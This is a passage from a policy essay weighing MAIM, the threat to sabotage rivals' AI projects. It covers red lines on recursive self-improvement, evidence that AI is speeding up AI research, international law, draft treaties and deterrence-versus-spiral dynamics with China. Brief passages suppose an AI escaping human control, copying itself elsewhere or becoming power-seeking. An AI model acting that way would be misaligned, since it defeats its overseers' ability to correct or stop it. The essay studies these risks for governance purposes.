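Vagueness can have advantages. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely approach a precise line, but might stay further away if the threat were less precise.

But with the power grid and the aircraft, the uncertainty is mostly about how severe an act must be to draw a response. The acts themselves are easy to recognize, and a government can stay well clear of them by leaving other countries' power grids and airspace alone. It cannot stay as clear of a recursion, because the forbidden research grows out of work it wants its companies to do. The legal comparison is also weak, because a court hears the defendant before deciding what was reasonable, while under MAIM the state that feels threatened decides for itself.

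Hendrycks had trouble being specific about the trigger too. When the host of the Lawfare podcast suggested to him that superintelligent abilities in cyberwarfare or biological weapons might be enough to trigger MAIM, he replied, "It would depend."

Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their lines through continuing talks. If talks fail, they say, a rival can learn from early escalation that it has crossed a line. Delaney also thinks a state could communicate a line by escalating gradually. But a state that learns of the line through sabotage has already crossed it, and the next threat is meant to make it stop, which is compellence rather than deterrence.

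### How near AI research already is to a recursion

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion, in which AI does all the research, from today's research, in which AI assists people. The largest AI companies are gradually moving from using AI as an assistant toward having it work autonomously.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

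In November the company followed this with a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at about 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). On these figures, research at OpenAI was partly autonomous, to a degree that varied by task.

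Outsiders have also studied Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks there examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for AI that builds better AI.)

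METR had far better access than a foreign government could normally expect, but it could not say precisely how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI R&D. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence METR saw but could not publish had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at Anthropic were also uncertain about the size of the speedup.

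A company and an outside evaluator can also disagree about whether the company has crossed a line it set for itself. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

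These findings do not show that a recursion has begun. METR measured how fast models were improving, and a company can double that rate while people still make the important decisions. But they make it hard to believe that a rival could identify the day a recursion starts. The share of tasks that agents complete could keep rising without an obvious break, and a company could nominally stay below the line by having a few employees approve every experiment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, which makes the line harder to monitor.

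The gradual change also affects whether a threat is deterrence or compellence. A demand that a rival never hand its research over entirely to AI can still be deterrence, since OpenAI and Anthropic were not known to have done that. Companies already use AI to speed up AI research every day, so a demand that they stop would be compellence. A government that waits longer to state its demand will be asking its rival to give up more.

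### Whether an earlier line would be easier to see

Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, though he acknowledges that the stricter limits would delay some of AI's benefits. Such a line would also be harder to present as pure deterrence, because although a threat could deter a state from building larger data centers, using one to make it dismantle existing ones would be compellence.

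Even a limit on computing power needs inspection. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares the problem to the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on underground tests required intrusive inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

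Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Data centers and their power supplies are visible, and operators could provide records of chip use. But better monitoring can expose secrets that a rival could exploit, and limiting that exposure leaves more doubt about compliance. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

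Daley's agreement also depends on both countries wanting early warning more than they want to hide their progress. A country that expected its lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join, even though it is the country MAIM's supporters would most need to inspect.

### Denial before and after MAIM

The second defense of the label "deterrence" is that a government might decline to begin a project simply because it expects to fail, even if a strike would destroy nothing but the project. Snyder's deterrence by denial also works by making failure look likely, but he was thinking of attacks, such as an invasion that the defender's troops would defeat. MAIM extends the idea from defeating an attack to ruining a technology project.

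Extending the term "deterrence" to threats to disable a program makes some sense, because a state that abandons a superintelligence project in the belief that saboteurs would ruin it has made its own decision and has not been disarmed by force.

Mueller's chapter also seems to support this, because he discusses preventive attack together with denial. He distinguishes three approaches to protecting AI projects from attack: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". The first includes intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening facilities, and keeping spare capacity. Mueller says its logic can extend to destroying offensive capabilities before the adversary can use or even develop them, which he calls "essentially mounting preventive attacks of one's own".

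Mueller does not call a preventive attack a form of deterrence. He says his approaches resemble denial, punishment and positive inducements, with some differences, and that most measures in the first approach, the one resembling denial, are unconditional. A hardened data center is hard to damage whatever the enemy decides, and a preventive attack likewise reduces the enemy's capability without waiting for its decision. MAIM's claim to deter, however, depends on the target being safe if it holds back. Mueller's first approach therefore fits a MAIM strike better than the threat of one. He also suggests that "defensive deterrence" might be a better name for denial, and that name describes protecting one's own data centers more naturally than destroying someone else's.

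Mueller adds that denial works only if the attempt is expensive, because a state has little reason not to try something cheap, even if it is unlikely to succeed. The first version of the worked example ignored the cost of building the AI, so continuing was worth 20. If the state still has to spend 25, continuing is worth 20 − 25 = −5, and the threat of sabotage deters without any penalty. Once the state has spent 10 of the 25, continuing is worth 20 − 15 = 5, and the same threat fails. So denial, too, is easier before a program starts.

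Commercial AI makes denial even harder. Companies already build data centers and train models to sell to customers, so trying for superintelligence may add little cost. If companies would spend most of the money anyway, a government may decide that even a poor chance of success is worth taking.

### Which side is practicing denial

The older meaning of denial fits a state that protects its own AI project, because that state denies success to an attacker, as Snyder's defending troops would. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would deter an attacker by leaving it little to achieve. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI infrastructure.

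In MAIM, the potential attacker claims to practice deterrence by denial, and the project's owner is supposed to leave the project vulnerable. One state could therefore threaten to destroy a data center while the other reinforced the building, and both could describe their policy this way. The term would then no longer distinguish the defender from the attacker, unless building superintelligence is itself a kind of attack.

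That is a serious drawback, because denial in Snyder's sense reassures a rival in a way MAIM's does not. Troops guarding a border do no harm to a neighbor that stays on its own side, even if their commander misjudges its intentions for a while. A state enforcing MAIM would have to damage property inside its rival's territory, and if it misjudged the rival's intentions, it could attack a harmless project.

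### What the wider term still excludes

MAIM's supporters can fairly reply that even the wider meaning of denial excludes many preventive attacks. It excludes Stuxnet, because Iran received no warning. It excludes the strike on China's nuclear facilities that American officials debated in 1964, because they never told China how to avoid it. It also excludes the final ultimatum to Saddam Hussein, because giving up weapons would not have prevented the invasion.

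Israel's 2012 red line on Iranian uranium fits the wider meaning of deterrence much better, because Iran knew the limit and stayed below it. Inspectors could measure the uranium in kilograms, but nobody has a comparable measure of how autonomous AI research has become.

Critics can answer that the wider term still includes too much. A government could threaten to bomb any rival that became too strong, describe the bombing as denial, and claim to be practicing deterrence. The threat would count as deterrence only if the government told the rival how to avoid being bombed and kept its word. Even then, it would be deterrence only while the rival was deciding whether to comply.

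Whether a threat counts as deterrence also depends on its results. In the worked example without a penalty or a building cost, the target continues every time and the threatener strikes every time. The strikes stop 80 percent of the projects, which might satisfy the threatener, but the threat deters none of them. Repeated failures might eventually persuade a rival to give up, as Israeli officers hoped in Syria, but to show this the threatener would need evidence that the rival had stopped trying, not just a count of ruined projects.

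If the threat fails and the state bombs its rival's data centers, the bombing would be a preventive attack despite the earlier warning. It would be one even if, as supporters could say, it helped deter the next project. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was also a preventive attack, although Begin announced afterward that Israel would stop any enemy from developing weapons of mass destruction.

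## Whether building superintelligence is aggression or a danger to all

A state that bombed a rival's AI project would have to justify the attack, even if it had meant its earlier threat only as a deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja offer two justifications. One is that a state trying to dominate others through superintelligence is already an aggressor, so the others may defend themselves. The other is that the AI may be impossible to control, in which case the project endangers every country, including the one building it.

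MAIM's supporters usually give both reasons together, but the two reasons justify different actions against different targets. They also partly weaken each other. As *Against racing to AGI* observes, a state can gain a decisive advantage from an AI only if it keeps control of the AI. If there is a 60 percent chance that the state would lose control, the chance that it would dominate anyone is at most 40 percent.

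### Whether a bid for dominance is an armed attack

Hendrycks and Khoja make the first argument in reply to Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They answer that the pursuit of total dominance deserves that description instead. They argue that this pursuit "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening to sabotage it can be a proportionate way to keep some balance of power.

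Under the UN Charter, an "armed attack" triggers the right of self-defense. "Act of war" is a looser term. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression as the use of armed force by one state against another, with examples such as invasion, bombardment and blockade. Training an AI uses no force against anyone. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack. It also found no rules limiting a state's armaments except those the state had accepted. If building up an arsenal is not an armed attack, then building an AI that might later design weapons is not one either. In 1962, American lawyers thought it would be difficult to argue that even action against Soviet missiles in Cuba was self-defense.

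Supporters could reply that if a state waited until a superintelligence attacked, it would have nothing left to defend itself with. This is the last-chance argument Israel made about Osirak, and it still needs evidence that the rival means to attack. A government might want superintelligence for profit or medicine, or because it fears being dominated. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no state could trust a rival's promises, but that doesn't show that the rival plans to attack.

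If building superintelligence is aggression, then two countries racing to build it would each be committing aggression against the other, and each would have a right to attack the other in self-defense. This is an odd result, because in an ordinary war at most one side can be lawfully defending itself against the other.

### Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect their owners

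The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would bring total dominance. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with far better AI could not safely invade a country that can destroy some of its cities. North Korea, for example, is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

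To escape this vulnerability, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. Fearon points out that such a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. For example (the numbers are not his), a strike with 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. The rival could also use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move its missile submarines into a large lake. Even if the state had perfect missile defenses, the rival could smuggle a bomb into the country.

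Fearon sees less reason for extreme measures to stop another state from building superintelligence first. The main exception he allows is an AI that could control people's minds. If he is right, China might lose influence, or a war over Taiwan, if the United States built superintelligence, but the United States still could not conquer China. A state is not an aggressor merely because its success reduces a rival's influence.

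His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also concerns what AI could actually do, while Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, but that mistake would not make its rival's research an act of aggression.

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten global security by acting on their own. His argument against the fear of domination therefore doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI. Nuclear retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose, but an AI acting for itself might have none.

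### A danger that does not depend on hostile intent

Hendrycks and Khoja note that even the allies of a state that began an intelligence recursion would have reason to worry. International law has a plea called necessity, which covers dangers that nobody intends. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for this plea in 2001. A state may break an obligation to another state if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril" and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A state cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger.

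The commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other measures had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Nobody had attacked Britain, and it did not accuse anyone of planning an attack.

Necessity is much harder to plead for an attack on a data center in a rival's territory than for one on an abandoned ship. Lawyers generally agree that necessity cannot excuse aggression, so the plea would be more useful for a limited cyber operation than for a missile strike. The danger must also be imminent. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a long-term danger could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable, though it rejected Hungary's plea.

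Loss of control is not certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. The paper considers even that risk unacceptable, and the arithmetic behind Cheney's one percent doctrine would support this view. But a 10 percent chance falls well short of the court's test.

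Philosophers of self-defense and just war have argued over a similar problem, which they call the innocent threat. Robert Nozick imagined someone thrown down a well who will crush a person trapped at the bottom unless the trapped person destroys the falling body with a ray gun. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it was permissible for the trapped person to shoot. Michael Otsuka disagreed, because the falling person is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be. Jeff McMahan considered a careful driver whose car goes out of control and threatens a pedestrian. He argued that the driver bears some responsibility because the driver chose an activity known to carry a small risk.

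A laboratory that starts a recursion resembles McMahan's driver more than Nozick's falling body, and its managers have heard far more warnings than most drivers. Interfering with their work is therefore easier to justify. It is also easier to justify because the philosophers were discussing killing, and wiping out a training run is a much smaller harm. A missile strike that killed cleaners and guards would be much harder to defend, because they did not choose the research.

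If the research itself is dangerous, the reason for stopping it applies wherever it happens. A government that sabotaged a foreign recursive self-improvement project while running its own would add to the danger it claimed to fear, which would also defeat a plea of necessity. Fearon writes that if advanced AI could do anything physics allows, as some people assume, racing to build it makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

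The two justifications can also call for opposite remedies. Proof that an American laboratory could control its AI would reduce the danger to everyone but might increase China's fear of domination. Giving China the same technology would restore the balance of power but create a second project that might escape control. Inspecting and limiting both countries' research would address the shared danger. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would leave that danger in place and could make a runaway project harder for outsiders to stop.

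### A private American laboratory and a Chinese decision

Suppose a private American laboratory hands all its research over to AI. Chinese spies find out, and Beijing considers sabotage.

To claim that it is resisting aggression, Beijing first has to connect the laboratory to the US government. A company's conduct normally counts as a state's only when the state directs or controls it. If Washington were running the project to disarm China, and if a bid for dominance counted as an armed attack, Beijing could use proportionate force against the project and the military units meant to use its results. This argument would not justify force against a British laboratory doing the same research for commercial purposes. Beijing's right to use force would end if Washington abandoned the attempt or credibly shared control of the system. It would also end if China caught up, so Beijing could continue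 its own recursion in the meantime.

Beijing might not want to attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that it could instead let the Americans win the race, steal their research and try to make better use of it. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private laboratory. That doubt would make it harder to argue that the laboratory was an instrument of American aggression, but easier to argue that it was dangerous.

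If Beijing wants to stop an American laboratory because it endangers everyone, including Americans, the US government is a potential partner. Beijing should warn Washington, show it the evidence and ask it to pause the research or admit inspectors. It should also stop any similar research in China. If Washington refused and time was running out, Beijing could make a moral case for the least harmful interruption that would work, such as shutting down the computers. It would have no reason to attack American forces, or laboratories where people still directed the research.

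The method of interference would also matter, because corrupting the training data might produce an AI that was even harder to control. The right to interfere would end once inspectors confirmed that people were back in charge, or once the laboratory showed that its methods were safe. It would also end if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere, because destroying the laboratory would no longer remove the danger.

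Beijing would probably justify a threat against a rival's superintelligence project by saying both that the project was an act of aggression and that it endangered everyone. Other governments could judge how much the shared danger mattered to Beijing by whether it had paused work at its own laboratories.

### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

*Against racing to AGI* considers whether threats could keep both countries from racing. In its model, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The paper concludes that, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is not the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs a country never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival does.

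A penalty would change this. If sabotage or sanctions took 2 points from any country that races, racing would be worth 1 against a rival that holds back and −1 against a rival that races. Holding back would still be worth 3 and 0 in those cases, so it would be better in both. The penalty need not involve force, and the paper favors cooperation backed by verification and enforcement.

The paper raises two main concerns about deterrence. Threats could lead to military escalation, possibly nuclear, though a race could too, and the paper does not settle which is more dangerous. Governments might also train their AI systems to defeat an enemy, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. But threats might allow more time for safety research, so the paper does not conclude whether deterrence would raise or lower the overall risk of losing control. It predicts that any delay would be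 temporary, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until states no longer needed large data centers to advance.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate a world of mutual sabotage threats as carrying a medium risk of losing control of AI and a high risk of war. They point out that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. A threat directed only at bids for dominance would not deter that rush.

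They hope that the monitoring developed under such threats could help countries build an "off switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence could lead to an agreement, because wary states would not accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations. This reasoning supports threats more strongly as a temporary measure than as a permanent arrangement.

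### Force in support of an agreed halt

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes enforcing safety standards from striking preemptively. Enforcement responds to a violation of a well-defined standard, while the temptation to strike preemptively arises partly because no such standard exists. Brundage would reserve threats of force for extreme cases, such as removing human oversight from AI systems that do high-risk research, which is close to MAIM's red line.

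Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would prevent companies from training new models at a scale they have already reached. Inspectors could check compliance with this limit far more easily than they could detect the start of a recursion. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

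If sanctions and other measures failed, or in an emergency, a member could take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. As soon as security allowed, it would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the forbidden activity had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate. These provisions would provide much of the assurance that Iran and Iraq lacked.

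The draft justifies protective actions as self-defense. Consent would be a better basis, because neither exceeding a training limit nor building superintelligence is an armed attack. States have consented in advance to intervention on their own territory. For example, the African Union's founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after its assembly decides to.

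Scher and colleagues would let a single member act first and have the treaty's Executive Council review the action afterward. But the whole council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to agree to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data center, but not an attack on it. The treaty would serve its purpose better if inspections were easier to approve than attacks. Scher and colleagues also mention that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's AI chips, which could enforce the halt without bombing.

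A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it resumed the forbidden work. The draft also permits attacks on countries that never joined. Those countries would not have consented to any limit, so the coalition would have to justify an attack by arguing that the research endangered everyone. Its members could make that argument more credibly than a state enforcing MAIM alone, because they would already have stopped the same research at home.

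## How the threatened side reads the threat

A state that threatens a rival's AI project, alone or as a member of a treaty, needs the rival to hold back, but a frightened rival may speed up instead. The political scientist Robert Jervis described both responses in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Scholars now call his two accounts the deterrence model and the spiral model, and they lead to opposite advice about whether to make the threat.

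### What each model assumes

The deterrence model is the view that conflict comes when an aggressive state doubts its opponents' resolve, and that firm threats therefore keep the peace. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on Jervis's book, describes how such a conflict develops. A state makes concessions to an aggressor, hoping for better behavior. The aggressor concludes that its threats worked and demands more. When the first state then stands firm, the aggressor doesn't believe the warnings and goes too far. The usual example is the appeasement of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

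According to the spiral model, threats against a fearful, defensive state make it more hostile and bring on the conflict the threatener wanted to avoid. The target becomes angry or afraid, and more willing to use force. The threatener decides it was too mild and makes harsher threats, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. The usual example is the outbreak of World War I in 1914.

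A spiral can start without malice. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* traces the problem to the lack of any international authority over states. Even a state that is satisfied with what it has must look after its security, and its precautions can make others less secure. This is the security dilemma, and leaders may understand it fully. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats spirals that begin with such deliberate precautions as a separate type, because different causes need different solutions.

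In other spirals, leaders don't realize how threatening they look. According to the MIT handout, governments tend to believe that the other side forced them to act aggressively, and that the other side knows this. They then mistake the other side's fear for malice. Talks can correct that mistake, but they help less when two governments understand each other and still feel unsafe.

### A threat to sabotage AI on each model

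In the deterrence model, a target that wants to dominate others through superintelligence looks for signs that nobody will resist. A clear threat to sabotage an intelligence recursion shows that its rivals will resist, so the target holds back or settles for slower research. If its rivals said nothing, it would press on and be less likely to believe a later threat.

Now suppose the target wants AI for economic growth and fears that others will dominate it. It can't safely stop, because the state making the threat might go on to build superintelligence. On the spiral model, the target hides its research, hardens its data centers and hurries. If its rival has a 5 percent chance each month of finding and wrecking the project, a 24-month project has a 29 percent chance of surviving (0.95²⁴), while a 12-month project has a 54 percent chance. Skipping safety tests may be the easiest way to save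 time, so the threat could make the target more likely to lose control of its AI.

Each of these steps can look like proof of bad intent. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiation, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But the more likely a peaceful but frightened state would be to do the same, the weaker this evidence is.

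Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival wants dominance. A rival that wants dominance would harden its data centers 90 percent of the time, and a peaceful rival that nobody had threatened would do so 30 percent of the time. If the government sees hardening, it should raise its estimate to 56 percent:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56

But if the government's own threat would lead 80 percent of peaceful rivals to harden, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent, because hardening is then almost worthless as evidence. A government that overlooks the effect of its threat will still arrive at 56 percent, the kind of misjudgment that drives a spiral.

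A refusal to negotiate is better evidence than hardening alone, but a state that is already being sabotaged has other reasons to refuse. For example, Iran kept inspectors out after the bombing of its nuclear sites partly because the inspectors' reports could help its enemies find its uranium.

To tell whether a rival is ambitious or frightened, a government can watch how it responds to reassurance. A frightened state should relax when given good reason to feel safe, while an ambitious one should use the opportunity to get ahead. Withdrawing a threat altogether would be a risky test, so a government could instead take a small, reversible step, such as opening one of its own data centers to inspection, and see whether the rival does the same.

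Past behavior may not settle how a threatened state reads a threat. Iran stayed below Israel's public red line on uranium after 2012, as the deterrence model predicts, but it enriched further after covert attacks in 2020 and 2021.

### The hair-trigger objection

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr thought MAIM would produce a spiral. In a passage Mazarr quotes from their 2025 essay, they argued that nobody would know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. Each side would therefore watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If each of two countries had only a 2 percent chance per year of attacking because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would still be about 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰).

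Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is an objection to racing for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's safeguards would make mistakes less likely. They are right that the fear begins with the race, since in RAND's one-round model both countries sabotage each other even without a doctrine of doing so. But adding possible preemptive strikes to the model makes the race less stable, which supports the objection. So MAIM's talks and inspections have to prevent more mistakes than its threats cause. The threats could come quickly, while inspections would require an agreement that the two countries have not made.

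Beliefs about the race also affect how aggressively people respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. MAIM's proponents publicize this belief along with the threat. Officials who come to share the belief may be quicker to attack, though they may also see more need for the safeguards that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

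The two sides may also disagree about what a threat means. *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), also by Jervis, explains that deterrence can go wrong if the two sides hold different beliefs about how much harm the threatener can do or how likely it is to do so. An American official might consider the loss of one training run a mild warning, while a Chinese official might see it as the start of a campaign to keep China poor and weak, and respond as if to that campaign.

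Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, agrees that ambiguity before AGI arrives makes miscalculation more likely but, unusually, concludes that developing AGI faster could make the situation more stable. This would help only if AGI's arrival ended the ambiguity. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that it would. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and assessments of them are often wrong, so two countries could both believe they would win a war.

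### Chinese views of advanced AI

Americans often justify racing by saying that China won't slow down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports repeatedly hearing people in the AI industry defend American strategy this way after admitting that they are not experts on China.

Mazarr finds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect China to face a profound disadvantage soon. The experts reportedly consider spreading AI through the economy as important as having the best model. They also expect China's open-source models to bring lasting influence abroad, even though these models are less powerful. If so, Mueller's suggestion that Beijing might let the Americans win the race and then steal their research becomes more plausible. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly finds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress,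 partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on the industry. Some of this restraint may therefore be temporary, and a company with more chips might choose to race.

Chinese state media reject the idea of a race. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete without their rivalry turning into domination. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who criticize the American "winner-takes-all" view. According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, no major power wants to fall behind, but no country can manage the worst risks alone. These articles are good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, but weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

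China's leaders worry about AI, though not always in the way that MAIM's proponents do. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that China judges AI's dangers partly by how they would affect the Communist Party's hold on power. A government with these fears might regulate AI strictly at home without expecting an American superintelligence to conquer it.

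Chinese views were changing in November 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

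Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to be starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they could approach MAIM's red line while thinking they were doing ordinary engineering.

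### Which model fits China

Applying the conditions in the MIT handout gives a mixed answer. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it is testing whether others have recognized its aims. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", but wanting to lead in technology does not necessarily mean wanting to rule rivals.

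Threats are also more dangerous when the target considers its own conduct legitimate. China regards developing AI as legitimate, as most governments do. If its engineers consider self-improving AI an ordinary idea, they may see even a threat limited to self-improvement as an attack on normal research.

Other conditions favor the deterrence model. China is strong, and a strong state is more likely than a weak one to assume that a concession came from fear. The handout also warns against giving up resources that add to the other side's power, because a state may want more once it is able to take more. Advanced AI is such a resource. Even if China were content to share the lead in 2026, it might have larger aims once it had superintelligence.

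These last conditions concern what China could do. The evidence about what it wants fits the spiral model better, so for now a threat is more likely to frighten China into hurrying than to stop it from seeking dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. That assumption is prudent, but an analyst can understand the danger of an American superintelligence without wanting a Chinese one to dominate the world.

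By the same test, a Chinese official looking for evidence that the United States needed deterring would find plenty. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI.

China's view could change quickly if an American lead began to grow. Delaney stresses that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first, and thinks China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war to stop seemingly harmless research by a nuclear power, and expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a preventive attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A campaign to alert Beijing to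 the danger could therefore make it more careful with its own AI but also more willing to attack American projects.

### Resilient Equilibrium, AGI Rideout and MAIM

Mazarr admits that the no-attack pledges in his Resilient Equilibrium would not be enough, because the United States and China trust each other too little. He would add cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He would also have the United States avoid using its new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others.

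The rest of the strategy depends less on trust. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks. It would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack its AI without consequences. Most of this fits the spiral model, but the investment might not, because a leading country that invests to avoid falling behind looks much like one that is racing to dominate.

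Chinese and American leaders have taken first steps toward reassurance. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the US government said the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) In its account, China said AI must remain under human control. Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building measures, meant to make accidental escalation less likely, and notes that they include no verification or enforcement. In November Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting gave few details.

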